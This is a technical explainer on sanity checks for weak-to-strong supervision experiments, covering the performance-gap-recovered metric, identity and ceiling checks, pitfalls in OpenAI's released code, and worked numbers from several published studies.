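# Sanity checks for weak-to-strong supervision experiments

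## The experiment and what its score compares

A weak-to-strong supervision experiment measures how much a capable AI model can learn from a less capable one. Researchers have a small model label examples, train a larger model on those labels, and score both models on examples that neither has seen. The larger model often scores higher than the small one, and the size of that gain is the result. Sanity checks are extra runs of the experiment whose outcome the researcher has good reason to expect, so a different outcome points to a mistake in the data, the code or the settings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, set out the basic design, which later studies mostly follow.

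Researchers run this experiment because they cannot yet directly test how well humans can supervise models more capable than themselves. AI companies shape their models partly by having human raters judge the models' answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of new code, which even experts would find very hard to understand. In the experiment, the small model stands in for the humans, who would be the weaker party, and the larger model stands in for the system they would have to supervise.

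A student won't obviously beat its teacher, because it is trained to copy the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. Researchers hope that the larger model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so that even flawed labels are enough to show it which task to perform. Burns and colleagues warn that using small models in place of human supervisors may give overly optimistic results. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and therefore at reproducing human errors, whereas the students in these experiments had no special training in imitating small models.

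### The steps of a run

Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions, such as those in the science dataset SciQ, into yes-or-no items. Each item has one question, one candidate answer, and a label of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In one SciQ item printed in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the question is what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain, the candidate answer is "acid snow", and the label is 0. The labels that come with the dataset, which the experiment treats as correct, are the *true labels*.

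Before any training, the researchers set aside a *held-out test set*, which is used only for scoring. They split the remaining data in half, keeping all items from the same question in the same half. One multiple-choice question can yield several yes-or-no items. If these were split between the halves, a teacher that had trained on "acid rain" as a correct answer would find it easier to judge "acid snow" in the other half, and its labels there would be more accurate than its labels on new questions. The code repository for OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) splits the data at random, without this grouping. This does little harm for SciQ, because the code makes only one item from each question, but anyone who adds a dataset with several items per question has to add the grouping themselves.

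The small model has already learned from a very large body of text. A short further round of training on the first half, with true labels, now adapts it to one task. This step is called *fine-tuning*. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the model's final layer with one that has two outputs, one per class, and trained for two *epochs*, or passes through the data. The resulting model is the *weak teacher*.

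The teacher then labels the second half, whose true labels were not in its training data. Its predictions are the *weak labels*. A *soft* label keeps the teacher's probabilities, for instance 30% correct and 70% incorrect for "acid snow". A *hard* label keeps only the more likely class. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks. For chess puzzles, where the model has to produce a move, they used the move that the teacher rated most likely.

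A larger model, the *strong student*, trains on the second half with the weak labels in place of the true ones. If it trains too long, it tends to pick up the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues saw students' accuracy rise and then fall, sometimes well before the end of the first epoch when the student was much larger than the teacher. On the language tasks they therefore used *early stopping*, which means checking the model on a separate *validation set* during training and stopping when its score there stops improving. Their validation set also had weak labels. Nobody has the true labels in the situation the experiment imitates, so using them to choose the stopping point would give the student help that would not be available in that situation.

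Finally, a fresh copy of the larger model trains on true labels. Its test score is the *ceiling*, which Burns and colleagues describe as corresponding, intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows" about the task. (The two training scripts in OpenAI's repository differ on which half of the data this copy uses.)

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, lists the parts of the data in a way that makes a useful reference when reading someone else's code:

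| Part of the data | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training set | true | training the teacher |
| Strong training set | weak | training the student |
| Validation set | weak | deciding when the student stops |
| Test set | true | scoring every model |

### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of a run is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − teacher score) / (ceiling − teacher score)

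Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test items right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that matches the ceiling gets 1. A student that only matches its teacher's accuracy gets 0, and this includes one that copies its teacher perfectly, because it makes the same mistakes on the test set.

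PGR measures how much of a gap the student closed, not how good the student is. OpenAI's repository includes an image-recognition version of the experiment in which AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, teaches two newer models. One student reaches 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, for a PGR of 0.67. The other reaches 66.6% against a ceiling of 74.0%, for a PGR of 0.57. The second student is more accurate but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is higher.

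Most reported PGR values lie between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper that writes the same ratio in terms of errors instead of scores, notes that PGR "usually" falls within it. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher. Lang and colleagues report −0.11 for one training method on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the student scored 62.2% and the teacher 64.9%. PGR exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students trained with a method called ANCHOR scored on average 0.11 points above a model of the same kind trained on true labels, when the test data came from the same source as the training data.

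The ratio is also meaningless when the ceiling is no higher than the teacher's score. OpenAI's plotting code leaves such pairs out of the calculation. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because the teacher, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999 out of 1, which left almost no gap to recover.

### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers a human rater would prefer. The smaller models shared GPT-4's general design and training data, so "GPT-2-level" in the results refers to a level of ability, not GPT-2 itself.

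On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, including ones that contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. Chess results fell in between, with PGR close to zero for the smallest teachers and above 40% for some teacher-student pairs of similar size.

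These figures are old, and they come from models that outsiders could not retrain. The effect also appears in open models, though its size varies widely. EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that it kept, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student of 8 billion. Lang and colleagues, with GPT-2 as teacher and Qwen-14B as student, got a PGR of 0.46 on SciQ from plain fine-tuning, but 0.21 on the reading-comprehension set CosmosQA and 0.04 on BoolQ. *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true ones. PGR remains in use. In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report 0.23 for the best method that people tuned by hand and 0.97 for one that AI agents found.

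### Three models behind one number

When values range from 0.04 to 0.97, almost any result can look reasonable. PGR is calculated from the scores of three separately trained models, so an error in any of them, not only the student, changes the result. The table below changes one score at a time by five points in the invented example above.

| What goes wrong | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
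| Nothing | 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.50 |
| A scoring error understates the teacher | 55 | 70 | 80 | 0.60 |
| The ceiling model trains badly | 60 | 70 | 75 | 0.67 |
| True labels leak into the student's training | 60 | 75 | 80 | 0.75 |
| The student's training ends too soon | 60 | 65 | 80 | 0.25 |

Any of these could appear in a paper without looking suspicious. Real faults can be more complicated, because a badly trained teacher also produces worse labels, which lower the student's performance, and two errors can partly cancel each other out.

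The same error in a score changes PGR more when the teacher's and ceiling's scores are close together. Lang and colleagues report that on SciQ, with GPT-2 as teacher, the teacher scores 64.7, the student 77.9 and the ceiling 93.4. With a stronger teacher, Qwen-1.8B, the scores are 83.8, 88.1 and 93.4. PGR is about 0.45 in both cases, but a one-point error in the student's score would change the first value by 0.03 and the second by 0.10.

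Burns and colleagues measured how much one particular leak raises the score. To study how students pick up their teachers' errors, they deliberately stopped some training runs when accuracy on the *true* test labels was highest, a procedure they call cheating. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by about 10 percentage points over early stopping without those labels. The same paper credits an extra stage of training on reward-modelling text with 10 to 20 points, so a researcher who accidentally gave the stopping routine the true test labels could get a similar boost and mistake it for a real improvement.

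Such a mix-up is easy to make because OpenAI's repository uses the field name "hard_label" for two different things. When the data first load, the field holds the dataset's own answer. After the teacher has labelled the data, a field of the same name holds the teacher's prediction, and the true answer is stored in another field. The image-recognition script scores AlexNet on all 50,000 images but scores the students and ceiling models only on the roughly 10,000 held out for testing, so the three numbers in the formula aren't all measured on the same images. The effect is probably small with that many images, but it might not be with a few hundred test items.

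OpenAI describes the repository as "not well tested" and says its settings differ from the paper's, but reports qualitatively similar results with large gaps in model size and several random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run). Lang and colleagues built their experiments on this code and its default settings. Shared code makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it can also cause two studies to agree.

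Researchers can't detect this kind of error from the final score, so they have to look for it with runs whose outcomes are easier to predict. The two main checks each test a different part of the comparison. The *identity check* uses the same model as teacher and student to see whether the pipeline reports a gain even without a stronger model. The *ceiling check* trains the student on true labels, through the same pipeline that normally carries the weak ones, to see whether the student performs as well as that model should with correct labels.

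## Identity checks: when teacher and student are the same model

Researchers can run an identity check in three ways, listed here from least to most compute. They can score the teacher's own predictions as if a student had made them, train the teacher further on its own labels, or train a fresh copy of the same base model on those labels. Arithmetic determines the results of the first two. The fresh copy should score close to the teacher, but how close depends on the setup.

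### Scoring the teacher's own predictions

The check that takes the least compute requires no training and runs the teacher's test-set predictions through the code that scores the student. The "student" is then a perfect copy of its teacher, so PGR must be exactly 0 as long as the ceiling is above the teacher. The code that Burns and colleagues released already saves each model's prediction for every test item, next to the true answer.

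The student's scoring code has to score the teacher's predictions item by item. Copying the teacher's accuracy into the student's column would also give a difference of 0, but it would test only the subtraction. Suppose the teacher is right on 65% of a balanced set of yes-or-no items. If the student's code swaps the two classes, the score will be 35%. If the code has reshuffled the test items since the teacher predicted them, it will compare each prediction with the answer to another item, and the score will be about 50%.

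A less obvious mismatch can occur with AUC, which EleutherAI used to score its models. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct item a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If one scoring function receives the probabilities and the other only the yes-or-no decisions, the same predictions will usually get different AUCs.

The image-recognition script from Burns and colleagues would fail this check because it scores AlexNet and the students on different sets of images. AlexNet's accuracy on the students' smaller set would typically differ from its overall accuracy by about 0.4 points by chance. The gap between AlexNet and the lower of the two ceilings is 7.9 points, so a student identical to AlexNet would get a PGR of roughly 0.05 or −0.05.

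### Training the teacher further on its own labels

In the next check, the researcher loads the finished teacher, uses it to produce soft labels for the second half of the data, and continues training it on those labels, which should leave the model unchanged.

To see why, take one item. Let q_k be the probability that the label gives to class k, and p_k the probability that the model gives to it. The model calculates p from raw scores z, one per class, using p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Training minimises the cross-entropy between label and prediction:

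L = −Σ_k q_k log p_k = log Σ_j e^(z_j) − Σ_k q_k z_k

The second form follows because the label's probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating it gives

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

The labels are the model's own predictions, so p_k = q_k for every class of every item, and this gradient is zero. Each weight's gradient is a sum of these terms multiplied by other factors, so it is also zero, and a step of plain gradient descent leaves the model unchanged.

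If the teacher gives "acid snow" a 30% chance of being correct, the loss on that item is −0.3 log 0.3 − 0.7 log 0.7, and it should stay at that value, about 0.61, rather than zero. The check should instead use the size of the gradient on the first few batches, which takes seconds to print.

Those batches also show whether the teacher loaded properly. In the code from Burns and colleagues, the function that should reload a finished model builds the model, then reads the saved weights but never copies them in. This leaves the base model with an output layer of zeros, which gives every item a probability of 50%. If the label is 30%, the gradient is 0.2 instead of 0. A first sweep avoids the problem because it trains every model from scratch, but anyone who reuses this function for an identity check will run into it.

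Several ordinary settings also change the weights even when the code is correct. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training, so the model's predictions no longer match the labels it produced with the full network. *Weight decay* shrinks the weights a little at every step, regardless of the gradient. An optimizer that resumes with stored momentum keeps moving the weights in its old direction for a while. The released code uses no weight decay and leaves dropout off by default, "for determinism" according to a comment.

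The optimizer can cause trouble even when all of these are off. Both the released code and EleutherAI use Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size. On the first step, a weight with gradient g moves by

learning rate × g / (|g| + 10⁻⁸)

If g is exactly zero, the weight doesn't change. But the labels and the training predictions may differ in their last digits, for instance because the model processed the items in batches of different sizes. Suppose this leaves a gradient of 10⁻⁶. Adam then moves the weight by 99% of the learning rate, about as far as it would for a real training signal. Later steps only partly cancel when the rounding errors keep changing sign. This follows from the formula, which doesn't show how much a test score would change. Plain gradient descent avoids the problem because it multiplies the tiny gradient by a small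 learning rate, so the weight barely moves.

Hard labels give a nonzero gradient. The label for "acid snow" becomes 0% correct and 100% incorrect, while the model still predicts 30% and 70%, so the gradient is 0.3 for "correct" and −0.3 for "incorrect". Training makes the model more confident in the answer it already prefers. Accuracy should stay about the same, although predictions close to 50% can flip because all predictions depend on the same weights.

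The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to their training has a similar effect. EleutherAI writes the resulting loss as

L_conf = CE(f(x), (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x))

Here CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) the student's prediction, f_w(x) the weak label, and f̂(x) the student's prediction after rounding to 0 or 1. The constant α sets how much weight the rounded prediction gets. By the same derivation as before, the gradient is

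(1 − α)(p − q) + α(p − p̂)

where p̂ is the rounded p. In an identity check the first part vanishes and α(p − p̂) remains. With α = 0.5, the setting that EleutherAI used, the "acid snow" item has a gradient of 0.15 in each direction, half of what hard labels give.

This loss can also reverse a prediction, because the rounding threshold doesn't have to be 50%. EleutherAI set it to the median of the last 32 predictions. If that median is 75%, a prediction of 60% rounds down to 0, and training pushes the student towards "incorrect" even though teacher and student both lean towards "correct".

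In the released code, the weight α on the confidence loss starts at 0, rises to 0.05 over the first tenth of training, and then jumps to 0.5. The first gradient is therefore zero even with the confidence loss switched on, which can mislead someone who looks only at the first batch. It makes sense to run the check first with plain cross-entropy, where the answer is known, and then with the confidence loss for a few hundred steps to see how far that loss moves the model by itself.

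### Training a fresh copy

The full version of the check trains a new copy of the base model on the teacher's labels, exactly as if it were a stronger student. It takes as much compute as a normal run and uses nearly the whole pipeline, including the data split, the saved labels, the training loop and the scoring. The new copy should score roughly the same as the teacher.

The main script from Burns and colleagues, sweep.py, runs this check by default. It trains every model in a list on true labels, then pairs each one as teacher with itself and with every later model in the list. A list of two models produces five runs, two of which are same-model pairs. The seven models in the plotting notebook's full list would produce 35 runs, with seven same-model pairs. The notebook leaves these pairs out of its PGR calculation but still plots their accuracies.

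When the teacher and student are the same model, they are nearly identical. The new output layer starts at zero and dropout is off, so the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did. Each model also uses the same learning rate in both roles. The student trains on different questions, with the teacher's labels instead of true ones.

Other pipelines train the teacher and student with different settings. EleutherAI trained its teacher with a learning rate of 0.0005 and its student with 0.00008, and used early stopping only for the student. If a researcher put the same model in both roles in this setup, the student might beat the teacher only because its settings suited the model better. The student in an identity check should still keep the student's settings, since the real experiment uses them. If it beats the teacher, retraining it with the teacher's settings will show whether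 the difference in settings was the reason.

### Why a fresh copy can still beat its teacher

*Self-distillation* trains a fresh copy of a model on an earlier copy's predictions, and sometimes the student ends up better than its teacher. One plausible reason is that the teacher has learned coincidences in its training data, such as a misleading word that appeared in several correct answers. These cause scattered errors on new questions. The student may learn the teacher's consistent behaviour without copying all of these errors. It also trains on different questions, so it doesn't encounter the coincidences that misled the teacher.

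Early stopping can add to this, because a student that stops before it has copied all the teacher's mistakes may score higher than a teacher that trained for a fixed number of epochs. The student could also score lower than the teacher, since it trains on labels that contain errors and then adds errors of its own. Which effect is larger will vary between datasets.

A theorem gives a cleaner prediction under idealised conditions. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the model predicts a number and the error is the average squared difference. They call the error of the student measured against the teacher's labels the *misfit*. Their result is

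student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

so the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to copy the teacher.

Suppose, for example, that there are two inputs and the true answer to both is 0. The teacher predicts 3 and 4, for an error of (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. The student can output any number for the first input but always outputs 0 for the second. The closest it can get to the teacher is 3 and 0, so it reproduces the teacher's first mistake but can't reproduce the second. Its misfit is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, and its own error is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit (12.5 − 8).

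If the student is the same model as the teacher, it can produce any answers that the teacher can. It can fit the teacher's answers, 3 and 4, exactly, so its misfit is 0 and its error equals the teacher's. By the theorem, an identity check should therefore show no gain.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The loss is the squared error.
- The functions that the student can learn form a *convex* set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only a linear final layer.
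- One of those functions is the true task.
- The student finds the function that fits the teacher best over the whole data distribution.

A second theorem in the paper relaxes the last two assumptions and adds error terms, which shrink as the student comes closer to representing the task and as the number of weak labels grows. The theory therefore allows small departures from zero with a finite dataset.

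*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, and so to classification, which most weak-to-strong experiments use. The extension applies to an unusual training method that swaps the roles of label and prediction in the loss. The paper states that if the teacher is among the functions the student can learn, as in the same-model case, the student becomes the teacher and the misfit is 0. In its experiments, GPT-2 taught three larger versions of itself on four language datasets. As the size of the student increased, the misfit rose and the test loss fell. The experiments didn't include a GPT-2 student, which would have a misfit of 0 according to the theory.

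The theory doesn't guarantee what happens in an ordinary run. Full fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the convexity assumption fails, and early stopping keeps the student from reaching the best fit. Both papers also measure loss, which can improve while accuracy stays the same. Still, the theory gives a reason for an identity check to also measure how often student and teacher disagree. Frequent disagreement means that the student has not copied its teacher, even if their scores match, but it doesn't show which is better. When Charikar and colleagues made the weaker model the student, the misfit matched the amount of performance lost.

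### Same-size gains in other experiments

The largest same-size gains come from a different setting. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained language models from scratch to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), partly from real text and partly from a teacher's predictions. In one set of runs, teacher and student were the same size and were each trained on 50 billion tokens, but with different random seeds. The table gives the student's improvement over a model of that size trained on real text alone. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so an improvement means it fell.

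| Parameters | Perplexity, same kind of text | Perplexity, other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 3.8 billion | 1.2% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 8.0 billion | 0.8% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

All twelve numbers are positive, but some are easier to believe than others. They are relative changes, so a 1.5% gain on an accuracy of about 40% is only 0.6 points. The paper also reports the best of six mixtures of real text and teacher predictions, chosen separately for each type of evaluation, which tends to overstate the gains. Changing the seed alone can produce a difference this large. At 3.8 billion parameters, the teacher and the baseline model had the same training budget, yet their benchmark accuracies were 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%. The gains on other kinds of text are more convincing, because perplexities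 there differed by less than 1% between teachers and baselines with the same training budget.

The runs without real text are more relevant to a weak-to-strong experiment, because the student gets no true labels. Trained only on the teacher's predictions, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did worse than the baseline on all three measures, by 5.9%, 5.6% and 0.9%. So the same-size gains in this study depended on mixing in the real text. The comparison is still loose, because these students started with no knowledge and learned to choose among 128,256 possible tokens, whereas a weak-to-strong student has already learned from a large body of text and needs to choose between two answers. Lu and Liu also cite Born-Again Networks, a 2018 image-recognition study, as an earlier case where same-level distillation helped.

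EleutherAI tested self-distillation within a weak-to-strong experiment. The team trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B, had the trained Llama relabel its own training set, and trained a fresh Llama on the new labels. They then repeated the relabelling once. Training ran for up to three epochs and used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

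The team had reason to hope for a gain, because the second copy would do no worse than the first if it imitated it perfectly, and better if it picked up fewer of the remaining errors. But across 21 datasets, performance did not consistently improve over the first student in either round.

That is roughly what an identity check should show, but the procedure differs from a standard one. The first Llama relabelled questions it had already trained on, so the second copy trained on the same questions, and neither copy trained on true labels. EleutherAI's default loss also included the confidence term, which can change a student's predictions even when they already match its labels. The result is evidence against a large, general benefit from relabelling with the same model, but the scores varied between datasets, so it doesn't rule out a gain on any particular one.

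### What to report when PGR is undefined

PGR has no meaning for a same-model pair, because the teacher and the ceiling are the same model trained on true labels. In the current plotting notebook from Burns and colleagues, they are the same run, so the formula divides by zero. An older script in the same repository trains them separately on different halves of the data. This can be worse, because the formula may then return a meaningless number. For example, a teacher at 0.650, a ceiling at 0.652 and a student at 0.655 would give a PGR of 2.5.

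It is better to report the signed difference between the student's score and the teacher's, along with the share of test items on which the two models agree, which the image-recognition script already prints. To compare the difference with a real weak-to-strong result, a researcher can divide it by the gap between teacher and ceiling in the real experiment. The result is how much PGR would change if the student's score in that experiment moved by the same amount.

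A small replication of the language experiment shows why the identity check is worth doing. One user ran the repository's two-model example on a single rented graphics card, using GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2-medium on SciQ. When trained on true labels, GPT-2 scored 0.650 and GPT-2-medium scored 0.699, a gap of 0.049. The three runs on model-generated labels gave the following results.

| Teacher → student | Teacher | Student | Difference | Difference / 0.049 |
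|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 | 0.650 | 0.652 | +0.002 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2-medium → GPT-2-medium | 0.699 | 0.689 | −0.010 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 → GPT-2-medium | 0.650 | 0.655 | +0.005 | +0.10 |

Only the last row is a weak-to-strong result. In that run, GPT-2-medium gained 0.005 over GPT-2, an apparent PGR of about 0.10. When GPT-2-medium trained on its own labels, it lost 0.010. Scores in this setup can therefore move by more than 0.005 even when the two models are equally capable. This doesn't prove that the gain is an accident, but these runs give no good reason to believe in it.

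The gain and the loss are also small in absolute terms. The code caps the test set at 10,000 items, but all five accuracies are whole thousandths, which suggests a test set of 1,000. If so, the weak-to-strong gain is five questions and the loss in the identity run is ten, while the standard error of a single accuracy would be about 15 questions.

Each figure also comes from one run, without the several seeds or the large gap in model size that OpenAI used for its own results. Repeating the run with the same seed would add little, because the seed controls almost all the randomness in the code. A new seed changes how the data is split and which SciQ test questions appear with a wrong answer instead of the correct one. Because the tests therefore differ somewhat between seeds, each student's score should be compared with that of a teacher from the same seed before the differences are averaged.

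## Ceiling checks: training the student on true labels

In the ceiling check, the student trains on true labels. This shows whether the student can learn the task at all with the experiment's code and settings, and it provides the ceiling in the PGR formula.

The first use matters most when a result looks strange. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, trained Llama3-8B on labels from Llama2-7B. One of their tasks was to judge whether the narrator of a short story had behaved acceptably. The teacher got 79.0% right and the student only 60.5%. The same student model, trained with the same settings on true labels, reached 86.5%, so the cause is more likely to be in the weak labels, or in the code that passes them to the student, than in the training setup.

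A low ceiling can be a sign that something is broken, but sometimes the task itself is the cause. For example, the code that Burns and colleagues released includes a dataset of human preferences between chatbot conversations. Each item shows only one conversation of a pair, and the model must predict whether raters preferred it to the other. No model could do this perfectly, because a good conversation can lose to a better one that the model never sees. Before deciding that something is broken, a researcher can compare the ceiling with chance, with the teacher's score and with published scores for the same model and dataset.

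### Changing only the labels

The student's run and the ceiling run should differ only in their labels, so both should use the same examples in the same order, with the same loss, number of training steps and stopping rule. If the student stops early based on a validation set with weak labels, the ceiling run needs true labels for that set. Otherwise the ceiling model would seem to get worse whenever it correctly disagreed with the teacher, and training might stop too soon.

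Equal tuning is harder to arrange. If a researcher reports the student's best score from twenty learning rates but trains the ceiling model only at the default rate, PGR will probably be too high.

The image-recognition script from Burns and colleagues trains the student on weak labels and on true labels with the same learning rate and number of epochs, and prints the test accuracy after every epoch. If the ceiling model is still improving at the end, it needs more training. A flat curve is weaker evidence that it has trained enough, because the script lowers the learning rate almost to zero by the last epoch, and scores level off anyway. A better test is to double the number of epochs and see whether accuracy rises.

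The training method also affects the ceiling. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained large models on true labels in two ways. Fine-tuning the whole model gave an average accuracy of 82%, while training only a linear layer on top of the unchanged model (a *linear probe*) gave 72%. A fully fine-tuned student should be compared with the 82% ceiling, because using the 72% ceiling would make its PGR far too high.

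The form of the labels can matter even more. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 70B's ceiling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 80.4% when the labels were worked solutions and 30.9% when they were final answers alone. (The table's caption names Deepseek, but the scores match those given for Llama 3 elsewhere in the paper.) Both sets of labels were correct, so a report has to state what form the labels took as well as that they were true.

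### Which half of the data the ceiling model sees

The code for the language experiments from Burns and colleagues contains two versions of the ceiling run. In the older script, the ceiling model trains on the second half of the data, the same half that the student gets with weak labels. In the current script, sweep.py, each model trains on true labels once, and that run serves as both teacher and ceiling. The run uses the first half of the data, so a student and its ceiling model learn from different examples.

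The halves are random and equally large, so this shouldn't raise or lower the ceiling on average, but it does add noise to the comparison. Guo and Yang trained Mistral-7B on true labels twice, as a teacher on one half of the GSM8K training set and as a ceiling model on the other, and it scored 11.6% and 12.6%. On the story-judging task, split the same way, the scores were 89.4% and 89.8%. Other randomness in training may explain part of these differences.

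The current script also leaves part of the pipeline untested. The pipeline saves the student's labels to disk and reloads them, but doesn't do this with the ceiling model's labels. If the loading code swapped the two classes, the student would fail and the ceiling model would look normal.

A small change closes most of this gap. The saved file of weak labels also holds each item's true answer in the field "gt_label", but the training loop reads only "soft_label". A researcher can copy the teacher's output folder, overwrite each soft label in the copy with the true answer (0% or 100%), and give the script the copy in place of the weak labels. The results should go to a new subfolder, because the script would otherwise treat an earlier student's run as this one and skip the training.

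This version also trains the ceiling model on exactly the same examples as the student. The code removes texts that are too long for the teacher, then those too long for the student. The older script's ceiling run applies only the second filter, so if some texts are long, the ceiling model may train on a few examples that the student doesn't. The modified run still can't reveal a fault in the teacher's predictions, because the copy no longer contains them.

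### A scoring test with a known answer of 1

Another check needs no training. If a researcher runs the ceiling model's test predictions through the student's scoring code, PGR must be exactly 1.

This test complements the earlier one with the teacher's predictions, where PGR must be 0. The earlier test can't detect a wrong ceiling score because PGR's numerator is zero, and this one can't detect a wrong teacher score because the numerator and denominator are equal. The image-recognition script from Burns and colleagues would pass this test, because the student and the ceiling model share a test set, but it would fail the one with AlexNet's predictions.

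A single ceiling run can have a PGR other than 1 even when the pipeline is correct, because the plotting notebook uses the mean score over all seeds as the ceiling. If the teacher scores 60 and three ceiling runs score 79, 80 and 81, the runs have PGRs of 0.95, 1 and 1.05. The researcher should check that these average to 1.

The same averaging can also hide a real error. The notebook averages all true-label runs of a model on a dataset, even if they used different losses, and sweep.py passes the chosen loss to the true-label runs as well. Suppose a model scores 80 on true labels with plain cross-entropy and 76 with the confidence loss. After both sweeps, the notebook uses 78 as the ceiling for every student. With a teacher at 60, the true-label run with plain cross-entropy would get a PGR of 20/18, or 1.11, which would reveal that the ceiling mixes the two losses.

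### How much a ceiling error changes PGR

The image-recognition experiment shows how strongly PGR depends on the ceiling. AlexNet supervises linear probes on two models pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels. The table compares results from the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues with later results from their code repository.

| Student | Source | Teacher | Student score | Ceiling | PGR |
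|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | paper | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | paper | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | repository | 56.6 | 61.9 | 64.5 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B/8 | repository | 56.6 | 66.6 | 74.0 | 0.57 |

In the paper's results, as in the repository's, ResNet50 has the higher PGR even though it gained only 4.1 points over AlexNet, compared with 7.6 for ViT-B/8.

Suppose the paper's ceiling models had trained too briefly and each scored three points lower. The PGR of ViT-B/8 would rise from 0.42 to 7.6/15.3, or about 0.50. For ResNet50, the same error would lower the ceiling to 60.7, which is the student's own score, and raise PGR to a perfect 1.

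In general, if an error lowers the ceiling by a fraction e of the true gap, it multiplies PGR by

1 / (1 − e)

Three points are 16% of the gap for ViT-B/8 and 42% for ResNet50, so the factors are about 1.2 and 1.7.

Comparing the paper with the repository also shows why reports of PGR should include all three scores. For ResNet50, the student improved by 1.2 points and the ceiling by 0.8. With the old ceiling, the new student would have had a PGR of 0.75 instead of 0.67, so the higher ceiling offset almost half of the increase in PGR. For ViT-B/8, the ceiling fell slightly while the student improved by 2.4 points, and both changes raised PGR.

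### When the gap nearly disappears or reverses

In one of the experiments by Guo and Yang, Mistral-7B taught Llama3-8B to solve GSM8K problems. The teacher scored 11.6% and the ceiling was 12.6%. With a gap of one point, small differences between students produced enormous differences in PGR:

| Training method | Student score | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weak labels | 9.2% | −2.43 |
| Only labels on which the teacher was consistent | 10.5% | −1.07 |
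| More weight on the teacher's most frequent answers | 12.4% | 0.85 |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions. The best student answers about 42 more questions correctly than the worst, which may be a real difference. The gap between teacher and ceiling is only about 13 questions, roughly the standard error of a single score.

The paper's other runs cast more doubt on this gap. Mistral-7B also scored 12.6% when trained as a ceiling model on the same half of the data as Llama3-8B. The two models therefore did equally well with the same training data, and the whole gap equals the difference between two runs of Mistral-7B. PGR means little here because the experiment gives no evidence that the student is the stronger model.

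The scores are probably low because the prompt asks for the number on the first line and an explanation on the second, so the model has to answer before it can work anything out. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, Llama 3 70B lost almost 50 points when it had to answer without a worked solution. Asking for the solution first might raise the scores of Guo and Yang's models and make the gap wide enough to measure.

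On two other tasks, the same pair had a ceiling below the teacher's score. One was the story-judging task, and the other was Hellaswag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a sentence. Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in these cases and leave the cells blank. Filling them in shows why:

| Task and student | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellaswag, plain labels | 89.4 | 86.6 | 89.1 | 9.3 |
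| Hellaswag, consistent labels only | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.1 | −2.0 |
| Story judging, plain labels | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.5 | 7.8 |

A negative gap flips the sign of PGR. The student that beat both its teacher and the ceiling gets a PGR of −2.0, and the one that scored 22.5 points below its teacher gets 7.8.

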